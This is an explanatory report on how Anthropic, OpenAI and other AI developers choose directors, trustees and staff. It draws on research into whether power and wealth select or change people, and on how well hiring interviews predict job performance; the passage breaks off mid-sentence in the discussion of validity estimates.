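# How AI companies select and vet people for power, and how wealth and power change them

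## Who holds power in an AI company, and what the evidence can show

A small number of people decide what the most capable AI systems can do, when the public gets them and who may use the versions that the public never sees. Some of these people sit on boards. Others run the companies, lead the research or look after the computers that store the models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both built unusual structures to govern themselves, and both structures depend on who fills the seats. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called Anthropic's reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

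That gamble depends on whether people who reach power differ from other people to begin with, and whether power and money then change them. Psychologists, economists and management scholars have long studied both questions.

### Four groups of people

Directors act by vote, so one director can do little alone, but together they can dismiss the chief executive. Other people can replace the directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, elects a majority of the board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Stokel-Walker writes that under a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model even if the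 model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Executives make the daily decisions, and one person's judgement can be enough. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses the risks of a new model and recommends precautions, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether the model is safe enough to release. It is less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that the company's executives must defer to the board on such a decision. According to a forum writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the chief executive had a tie-breaking vote on the board before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. One of the seven seats was vacant, so ties were possible.

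Founders can also hold power as shareholders. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, that share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. No founder controls this vote alone. If most of them cannot agree, the share's vote follows the split among public shareholders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

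Senior researchers get their power from what they know, since they have no board vote and, in most cases, no executive authority. *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008), a review of research on rank in organisations, points out that a supervisor may depend on a subordinate's technical expertise, and that employees who run critical procedures can hold power over their managers if nobody else can do the work. A researcher who designs the tests for dangerous abilities in a new model would fit that description. She cannot order a release, but she can choose what to test, how to word the result and whether to stay at the company. How much power this gives her depends on how easily the company could replace her.

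The last group may have no say in any decision. Some staff need access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, to do their jobs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Some staff also work with models that lack the public safeguards, such as the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Security specialists use the term "insider risk" for the danger that someone misuses authorised access. An employee who can copy the weights unnoticed needs nobody's consent, whereas directors need a majority and a chief executive needs people to carry out an order.

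### Power, status and wealth

Power here means having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others, even against their wishes. This definition follows Sturm and Antonakis's *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the field for management scholars. Discretion is how much freedom a person has to choose, and the means can be pay, punishment, expertise or charisma.

A person needs both discretion and means, as OpenAI's directors found out in November 2023. They dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The directors had the discretion to dismiss him but lacked the means to make the dismissal last, partly because employees with no vote on the matter had the means to resist it.

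Magee and Galinsky define power more narrowly, as asymmetric control over resources that others value. This makes power easier to measure, because a researcher can find out what each side wants and who controls it. Sturm and Antonakis think the definition leaves too much out, since a charismatic leader can influence people even if he controls nothing they want. The wider definition suits AI companies better, because some of their staff may follow a founder out of conviction rather than for pay. The two reviews agree that influence is a result of power and that power can exist without it. A committee that has never stopped a release, for example, may still have the power to stop the next one.

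Status is the respect or admiration that a person has in the eyes of others. A celebrated scientist whom nobody consults about releases has status without power, while an unknown engineer with access to the weights is in the opposite position. Each can lead to the other, since people give budgets and posts to those they respect and sometimes come to respect those who control the budgets. But status and power may be associated with opposite conduct, so a study of people with high status is a poor substitute for a study of powerful people. Sturm and Antonakis cite work by Blader and Chen in which people with more status treated others more fairly and people with more power treated them less fairly.

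Wealth is what a person owns. At an AI company, much of it may be vested equity, which is shares or options an employee has earned but may still be restricted from selling. Wealth often buys power, but Anthropic's share structure keeps the two unusually separate. The founders' special share carries votes but no claim on profits, while business partners such as Amazon and Google hold shares with a full economic claim and almost no votes. Each co-founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. That founder would be much less rich but just as powerful, so findings about how money and power change people would apply to them to different degrees.

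### Bad choices and bad effects

Suppose that people in high office lie or steal more often than other people. This could be a selection effect, meaning that they already differed from others before they gained power. Perhaps dishonest people want office more, or are better at winning it. It could also be an effect of office, meaning that holding power or wealth changed their judgement or conduct. Both can be true at once. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, by Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, adds that in research on managers' moral reasoning, a third factor may influence both rank and reasoning. For example, a ruthless company might promote people fast and also teach them to cut corners.

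In practice, selection effects are hard to separate from the effects of holding power. Sturm and Antonakis stress that power frees people to act on inclinations they already have. Someone inclined to steal may have a clean record because no earlier job offered anything worth taking. If they steal once they have power, that is still a selection effect, since the inclination came first, but a check of past conduct could easily miss it.

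The distinction matters because there are two broad remedies, vetting and safeguards. Vetting means checking a person's record, interests and character before, and sometimes while, they hold a position of trust. The idea is at least as old as Plato, who wanted to keep people out of office if it would tempt them to serve themselves. A safeguard is a rule or structure that limits harm no matter who holds the position, such as requiring a second signature or giving someone the right to remove the holder.

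An example with invented numbers shows how the remedies differ. A thousand candidates compete for 100 posts. One hundred of them would abuse office, and each of these is twice as likely to win a post as each of the other 900, who are honest. If an honest candidate's chance is *p*, then 900*p* + 100 × 2*p* = 100, so *p* is one in eleven. About 82 honest people and 18 would-be abusers win posts. Holding office then corrupts a tenth of the honest winners, or about 8 people, so about 26 of the 100 office-holders abuse their power.

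If a perfect screen removed every would-be abuser before the contest, all 100 winners would be honest on their first day. Holding office would still corrupt a tenth of them, leaving 10 abusers whom no earlier screen could have caught, because there was nothing yet to find. A more realistic screen, one that catches half of the would-be abusers, would leave 19.

Someone who merely counted the 26 abusers could not work out how much good screening would do. Quite different causes produce the same count:

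| What is going on | Would-be abusers' chance of a post, compared with honest candidates | Honest winners whom office corrupts | Abusers among 100 | Abusers after perfect screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and office together | 2 times | 10% | 26 | 10 |
| Selection alone | 3.2 times | none | 26 | 0 |
| Office, with no bias in selection | the same | 18% | 26 | 18 |

Safeguards apply to all 26 abusers, however they became abusers. Suppose any harmful act needs the consent of two office-holders picked at random. With 26 abusers among 100 office-holders, about 7 in 100 pairs would consist of two abusers. With 10 abusers, about 1 in 100 would. The remedies address different parts of the problem, but they help each other because the people who operate a safeguard were also selected somehow.

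The sum also assumes that the two signers are independent, which they may not be in practice. *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, makes the related complaint that, by its count, only two of the 11 people on the OpenAI Foundation's board are not also directors of the company the Foundation is supposed to control.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The numbers above are invented, and nobody knows the real values. Researchers use several kinds of evidence to study them, and each kind can supply only some of them.

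Company documents are the best source on formal powers. Anthropic's prospectus sets out exactly which shares elect which directors, but it doesn't show whether anyone uses these powers, or how well. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little. The agreement that governs Anthropic's trust, for example, was not public when loops described it in October 2026. Documents also go out of date. OpenAI names eight directors of its Foundation on a page about a structure announced in October 2025, but the campaigners counted eleven a year later.

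Correlational studies compare people in power with people outside it, or senior managers with junior ones. Their great strength is that they cover real executives in real jobs. But a correlation is like the 26 in the example, a total with its causes mixed together. Sturm and Antonakis complain that much of the fieldwork on power and corruption never rules out that corrupt people sought power in the first place. Researchers can do better by measuring people before they get promoted, but then they have to wait years to see who rises.

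Laboratory experiments deal with this by handing out power at random. If the people who got it behave worse than those who did not, the difference is due to either power or chance. But the amount of power is very small. Many experimenters only ask people to remember a time when they were in charge, or have them play a manager for an hour, and participants may guess what result the experimenter wants and act accordingly. Giurge and colleagues avoided such prompts by letting students divide real money. Even so, a leader could earn at most €18.50, and one of the main results lost statistical significance when the researchers put back participants they had excluded because their anonymity was in doubt. How far such experiments apply to a founder with 240 million shares is a matter of judgement.

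This literature also needs some care because Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who published on power, fabricated data in many of his papers. An older forum summary, *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, advises readers to check anything connected with him, but also reports a co-author's statement that an investigating committee had cleared their joint work on power.

In a natural experiment, such as a lottery, chance or an outside rule decides who gets money or office, and researchers compare the winners with otherwise similar losers. The sums can be large and the effects can last for years, which no laboratory experiment can match. But lottery studies measure how a windfall changes people who buy lottery tickets. An AI executive has spent a career competing for the position, and may react to wealth more or less strongly than a lottery winner. Researchers also can't learn from a lottery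 for money how power over other people changes someone.

Case reports are accounts of particular events by journalists, investigators or the people involved. They can show the order in which things happened, and a single case can show that something is possible. The events at OpenAI in November 2023, for example, showed that a board can have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. Case reports are less reliable on motives. The OpenAI directors' reasons remain in dispute three years later, although an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. Case reports also can't show how often such things happen, because reporters have little reason to write about directors who do their job properly.

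## How company documents say directors and trustees are chosen

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the body at the top chooses its own members. Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees, the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose new Foundation directors, and shareholders vote on neither. The companies differ in what founders, employees and state officials can do if they dislike the choices.

### Anthropic's trustees

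Anthropic's board chose the first trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it described a year-long search, with interviews, for people of "thoughtfulness, strong character" and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. The board chose Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who ran charitable organisations; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; and Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair. After that, the existing trustees were to elect new ones. Each term lasts one year.

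Shah is the only one of those five who remains. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer of 2026; and Stubbs, who joined in October. The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, and it was still empty in late October.

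One-year terms let the trustees correct a poor choice quickly, but they also mean that a trustee who annoys the others can lose the seat within months. With four trustees in office, three votes make a majority.

Trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. The company reasons that in an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors, can sue them and often pay them in shares, so every formal pressure on directors pushes them towards profit. A trustee without stock avoids that pressure but may face others. Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee can go on to a senior job at the company he was overseeing. There is no sign that the prospect influenced him, but a trustee who hoped for such a job would have a reason to stay on good terms with management, and the stock ban doesn't remove that incentive.

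Gifts could raise a similar problem. In October Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that will donate to philanthropic organisations. At the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) reported for its public offering, those shares are worth about $70 billion. Shah and Fontaine both run nonprofit organisations. If the fund ever supported an organisation that a trustee runs, that trustee would gain from Anthropic's success without owning shares.

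### Seven seats on Anthropic's board

The trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove most of the directors. The trust gained this power in stages. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. In April 2026 it announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given the trust's appointees a majority.

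Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who follows the trust, answered the question of whether it really elects a majority with "Kinda". One reason for caution is that Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four board seats, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October, according to loops. While his seat was empty, the trust's appointees made up three of the six sitting directors. They could not have outvoted management even if all three had agreed, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

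| Seats | Holders in October 2026 | Who elected them before the share sale | Who elects them after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The trust | The trust |
| Two | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Holders of common stock | Voting shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by the founders |
| One | Yasmin Razavi | Investors with voting preferred stock | Voting shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by the founders |

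Hastings co-founded Netflix and is the lead independent director. Liddell served in the first Trump White House. Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister, is Anthropic's president and chairs the board.

The last row of the table shows a loss for investors. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat to represent their view. Under Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the founders' special share, Class F, carries 50.1% of the vote on every director whom the trust does not elect. The offering closed on 20 November, and the company was to issue the Class F share immediately before then. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that buyers of the ordinary Class A shares generally cannot affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote".

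Any four of Anthropic's seven co-founders can together decide any matter that needs a simple majority of the general vote, because they control a share that carries 50.1% of it. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three co-founders remain in the company that holds it. If only three remain and Anthropic counts the majority among them, two people could cast that 50.1%.

The founders fill three board seats and the trust fills four, so the founders cannot elect most of the board. The trust becomes relatively stronger when the founders' share ends. At that point, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. Staggered terms slow down a hostile buyer, who can replace only about a third of the directors each year. They also slow down shareholders with an ordinary complaint about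 pay or strategy, which is why most large American companies have given them up.

### What counts as independent

Stock exchange rules usually limit insiders' influence over nominations. Anthropic lists its shares on Nasdaq, which generally expects a majority of directors to be independent and independent directors to oversee the choice of candidates. A director does not count as independent if the company has employed them in the past three years, if a close relative is one of its executives, or if it has paid the director more than $120,000 in a year for anything other than board service. The board must also find that no other relationship would interfere with the director's judgement.

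Owning shares is not on that list. Nasdaq's view is that a large shareholding alone does not make a director dependent on management, and it may give the director a reason to watch management closely. Anthropic's trust is based on nearly the opposite idea, that the most important thing is for trustees to have no financial stake in the company. A director with a large holding of Anthropic stock could therefore be independent under Nasdaq's rules but ineligible to serve as a trustee.

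Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from several of its requirements. These are companies in which one person, group or organisation holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and it uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. A structure designed to keep the board independent of management has therefore allowed a senior manager to help choose candidates for it. The trust still has the final vote on its own four seats. For the other three, a founder helps to nominate the candidates and the founders' share then elects them.

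Two of the trust's appointees, Narasimhan and Liddell, were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee in October. Neither has a background in AI research. They may not need one for the committee's job of checking whether managers have followed their own procedures, but they have to rely on staff for technical judgements.

### Who can change Anthropic's rules

Anthropic expected the trustees to agree on most changes to the trust with either the board or the other stockholders. It also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who designed the structure, explains that the required majority rises over time, as the company gains experience with the trust and develops more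 powerful technology.

The size of the majority needed for the override is unclear, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October 2026. Loops found no override in the company's charter, which requires the trust's consent before anyone can turn the trust's share into ordinary stock, so the override must be in the unpublished agreement. The trust also appears to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which loops points out might oblige the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. If it does, "the trust elects a majority" would be technically true but misleading.

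The share sale seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can do so. Employees other than the co-founders receive a new kind of share, Class E, which has no economic value and carries a vote only on certain matters.

Before the sale, critics worried that an activist investor could buy enough stock to reach the threshold, remove the trustees, install managers who cared only about profit and sell at a gain. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders must agree, that plan fails. Amazon and Google, whose large holdings once made the same critics nervous, now have almost no votes. But requiring the founders' agreement makes another old worry more serious. The trust exists partly to check the founders, and it would be weakest when the founders and staff were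 united against it, which is roughly how OpenAI's directors lost in November 2023.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the company. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors and appoint the board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. OpenAI has no founders' share, and its investors have no equivalent of Anthropic's failsafe.

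OpenAI has something that Anthropic lacks, which is supervision by state officials. Attorneys general in the United States oversee charities. OpenAI could not comfortably restructure its business in 2025 without the agreement of two of them, in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and in California, where it is based. Both declined to object in October 2025, after OpenAI accepted conditions. Several concern who sits where:

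- The Foundation keeps its power over the seats on the board of the business.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission and must leave shareholders' financial interests aside.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the business but can attend all of its board meetings.
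- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, Kolter included, had to be people who did not also sit on the board of the business.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The committee can halt a release, which gives its members more direct control over a model than Anthropic's trustees have. The trustees receive advance notice of some major steps, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares, but to stop one they would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected.

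The rule about two separate directors is a weak safeguard because it lets the two boards consist largely of the same people. If the count in *OpenAI Report Card* is correct, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards, so OpenAI meets the minimum exactly. The Foundation directors' right to replace the company's directors is then mostly a right to replace themselves. Overlap does have practical advantages, since directors of the business see far more information than an outside board would.

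OpenAI rebuilt this board after the dismissal and return of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Of the eleven directors, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, served on it before the dismissal. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair. In 2024 the board added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had led the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Kolter. Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joined in January 2025. David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank; Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY; and Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined in 2026.

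Christiano has unusually deep knowledge of AI safety for a company director, and he has helped to oversee two competitors. He left Anthropic's trust in 2024 to lead safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models before release. Nobody can credibly test a company's models for the government while sitting on its board. An OpenAI director who kept a role at the institute would have to stay out of all government work on OpenAI, and probably out of work on its rivals too, because a harsh report on a competitor could help OpenAI. None of the ties on Nasdaq's list covers this conflict, which would deprive the government of an impartial tester without giving the director a reason to favour management.

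The conditions of 2025 may not be permanent. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) predicted that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure hurt its valuation in a public offering, adding that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". This prediction isn't evidence about the agreement, but the conditions do depend on two elected officials, and later their successors, wanting to keep them.

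### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The other large American developers have a more familiar structure, in which founders hold most of the votes. At Alphabet, which owns Google, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold stock with ten votes a share and together control slightly more than half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about three-fifths of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk has the decisive vote at SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in 2026. Other shareholders at these companies can vote for directors but cannot outvote the founders.

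None of the three has a body like the trust or the Foundation, so the founders can choose an entire board. Anthropic's founders control the election of fewer than half of the directors, and no one founder controls their joint vote. That second limit matters less if the seven founders think alike. They left OpenAI at around the same time to start a company together, and two of them are siblings. Dividing control among them is a better check than leaving it with one person, as with Zuckerberg, but it may be a much weaker check than dividing it among seven strangers.

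Founder control has become common beyond AI. According to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies that went public that year, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### Published criteria and disclosed checks

Anthropic says publicly that it wants trustees from AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It also gives reasons for individual appointments. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", and Shah cited Stubbs's record of leading large scientific projects. Amodei pointed to Bernanke's experience of how economies react to disruption when Anthropic announced his appointment. These are sensible reasons, but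 the announcements are also advertising, and they don't show who else the trustees considered or what would have ruled a candidate out.

The choice of trustees has drifted away from the first item on the list. Christiano had made AI safety his career when he joined in 2023. In October 2026 the four trustees came from global health, national security, economics and physics, and Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". One could defend the change on the grounds that a trustee's main task is to choose directors, and Bernanke has probably seen more boards and committees at work than most AI researchers. But if a release were in dispute, the trustees would have to rely on others to judge how dangerous the model was, and the people best placed to judge work for the company.

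The only checks mentioned in Anthropic's 2023 account are the search and the interviews. It does not describe checking criminal records or finances, or talking to people who had worked under a candidate. OpenAI's announcements of new directors have likewise focused on careers and expertise. When OpenAI reported on its review of Altman's dismissal in March 2024, it announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline, but those apply to people already in the organization.

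Securities law requires companies with public shareholders to disclose each director's recent jobs, any substantial dealings with the company, and certain legal trouble in the past ten years, including bankruptcies, criminal convictions and findings of securities fraud. Private companies do not have to publish any of this. The requirements now apply to Anthropic's directors and top executives. They do not apply in the same way to the trustees who choose most of those directors, because the trustees are formally shareholders' representatives and hold no office in the company.

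Other institutions have done the most thorough vetting of some of these people. Bernanke went through government background checks and a Senate confirmation before he took over the Federal Reserve, and anyone who runs the National Security Agency needs a security clearance. An AI company that appoints former officials in effect relies on those investigations, which are old and were done for a different purpose. Investigators in 2005 wanted to know whether Bernanke was fit to run a central bank, not whether he would resist the management of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

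### The argument over self-selecting guardians

Anthropic justifies the trust by arguing that AI can do great harm or good to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain with it. If investors choose all the directors, no director answers to these people. A body that investors cannot appoint might protect these people. The company calls the trust an experiment and has said it is not ready to recommend it to others.

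*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) makes the fullest case against having trustees and directors represent society. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals" because society cannot instruct, reward or dismiss them. Most earlier critics had expected these trustees and directors to do too little, because a company that needs billions of dollars cannot ignore its investors, its partners, or employees whose pay depends on the share price. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but add that they may also do too much. Because no one can correct them, they may hurt investors and damage their own cause.

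Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company's Israeli licensee would lose its licence. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, and several American states sold Unilever securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls, so the directors' attempt to end those sales made them permanent. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the attempt to remove Altman ended with most of the directors gone and several safety-minded researchers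 leaving to found competitors.

The evidence for this pattern comes from very few companies. Fried and Reiter count only three that have ever had guardians with a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests, and one of those, Anthropic, has had no comparable crisis. Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked tolerably for two decades before it failed. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. None of this refutes their argument. Two failures are too few to estimate how often such boards fail, but they show that self-selection can leave no orderly way to correct a bad decision or appointment.

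Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Anthropic's failsafe, which allows others to remove the trustees, reduces the risk to investors. But they also see that trustees who know they can be removed have a reason to avoid the confrontations they were appointed for, which makes them more likely to do too little. Outsiders cannot judge how Anthropic has balanced these risks without the terms of the trust agreement. A removal threshold of 60% would make the trustees little more than advisers, while one of 95% would make them very hard to remove. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the number, and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity makes it difficult to justify keeping it private.

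Even a perfectly calibrated failsafe would make trustees accountable only to people with an interest in the company. The trust agreement also lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust's terms, but it doesn't give the public that right. OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect because an attorney general at least acts on the public's behalf and answers to voters.

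The case for founder control is simpler. According to people quoted in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the extra votes were meant to insulate the company's leaders from outside shareholders. The leaders could then delay a profitable but dangerous model without fearing that investors would replace them. The votes would also block a hostile takeover, which matters more than usual if the buyer would gain a very capable AI system. Investors also had a say in the arrangement. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported, and later investors could read the terms before buying shares.

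All of this assumes that the founders are the right people to protect. The prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but that is the company's assessment of its own founders. Shareholders' consent does little to justify the arrangement, because shareholders can agree to risk their own money but can't agree to risks on everyone else's behalf. Insulation works equally well for a founder who wants to hold back a dangerous model and for one who wants to release it.

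Supporters of extra votes for founders can point to share prices. Lichtenberg also reports Ritter's figures for technology companies that listed from 1980 onwards. In the three years after listing, those with several classes of stock returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks, and those with a single class returned 2.4 points less. But founders can demand extra votes mainly when investors are desperate to buy, so the better companies may have ended up with the more protected founders, which is the same selection problem that arises with people. The public also could not judge from a high return whether a protected founder had used the freedom well.

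## How staff are hired, and how well such screening works

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it went public, and most of them had not gone through anything like the year-long search for its first trustees. Some of these employees can access model weights or test whether a model is dangerous. The main screening that AI companies describe for people in such roles is the job interview.

### Interviews at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

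Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee told Mills that interviewers get suggested questions rather than a full script, which may explain the difference. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary and how they handled it.

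Daniela Amodei has said that the culture interview has existed "since day one". The question about the stock seems to be newer. Two former employees said they were not asked it, and posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that candidates were hearing it by 2025. A source in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) said that by the summer of 2026 Dario Amodei was worried that new staff were coming for the money rather than the mission. The Next Web collected mocking replies. The engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that the complaint was odd coming from Anthropic, which reportedly pays more than any other AI lab.

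Anthropic does not negotiate pay, so candidates gain nothing by bargaining hard, and those who want more have to go elsewhere. But the offers are large. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, found advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, not counting shares.

Anthropic begins screening for motives with its application form, which included the question "Why Anthropic?" and required an answer of 200 to 400 words, Fortune (2025) reported. The company's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists seven principles, ending with "Put the mission first", and describes Anthropic as a "low-ego organization". Boris Cherny, who created the company's programming tool Claude Code, also looks for people with small egos, according to Fortune (2026).

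OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes a process that puts more weight on skill. Candidates talk to a recruiter or manager, take a skills test and then spend four to six hours with four to six interviewers. The company also looks for "alignment with our mission and values" but lists no separate interview for it. Recruiters may ask for references at the end. Harvard FAS Career Services' *How to get and ace interviews at OpenAI* (2025) advises applicants to prepare for some big-picture questions but above all to be "a coding machine".

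Google DeepMind tells candidates that it will assess them on clearly defined criteria and that many interviewers will ask for examples of what they have done. Its employees may refer only people whose work and commitment to the mission they can vouch for. The three companies' guides for candidates contain nothing about criminal records, finances or honesty tests, though some checks may follow an offer.

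### How companies recruit senior researchers

Companies approach famous researchers directly. OpenAI employs "sourcers", who track who is joining which company and try to persuade promising people to interview. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had a list of researchers he wanted for a new superintelligence lab at Meta and approached them himself, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta has at times made offers to researchers without interviewing them, according to Huang and Victor in *Meta Pursues AI Talent With Quick Offers, Emails From Zuckerberg*.

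The size of pay offers to AI researchers is hard to establish because the people who quote figures often have an interest in them. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay, according to the commentator 宁明亮 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) put some offers at more than $100 million in total first-year pay, and cited a WIRED report of up to $300 million over four years. Google DeepMind has offered top researchers $20 million a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions*.

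The largest reported offer was from Meta to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. It could have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and a strong share price, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Tulloch refused it, joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms, and was leaving the company by September 2026.

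High pay seems to attract researchers better than it keeps them. By one count that 宁明亮 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The investor Deedy Das told Fortune (2025) that several researchers had turned down Meta's money and taken jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, though his firm, Menlo Ventures, has invested in Anthropic and so has a reason to repeat such stories. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic was by then attracting engineers from both companies, while rivals tried to keep staff with very high pay and strict noncompete agreements.

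This competition weakens screening where it matters most. A company can reject anyone who gives an interviewer doubts when it has hundreds of good applicants for a post, but it has much less freedom to do so when only a few people know how to do the work. Those few will probably also have more influence once hired.

### How well interviews predict performance

Psychologists judge a hiring method by its validity coefficient, the correlation between candidates' scores and a later measure of how they did in the job, usually their supervisor's rating. A coefficient of 0 means the scores don't help predict the ratings, and 1 means they predict them perfectly.

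If interview scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, and a company hires everyone who scores in the top half, then with a coefficient of 0, half of the people it hires will perform better than the typical applicant. The share rises to 56% with a coefficient of .19 and to 64% with .42. So even with a method that psychologists regard as good, a company will misjudge many applicants.

For years the standard estimates were higher than this. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that much of the difference came from a statistical correction. An employer can rate the job performance of only the people it hired. If it hired them for their high interview scores, those scores will be fairly similar, and their link with performance will look weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust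 the correlation upwards.

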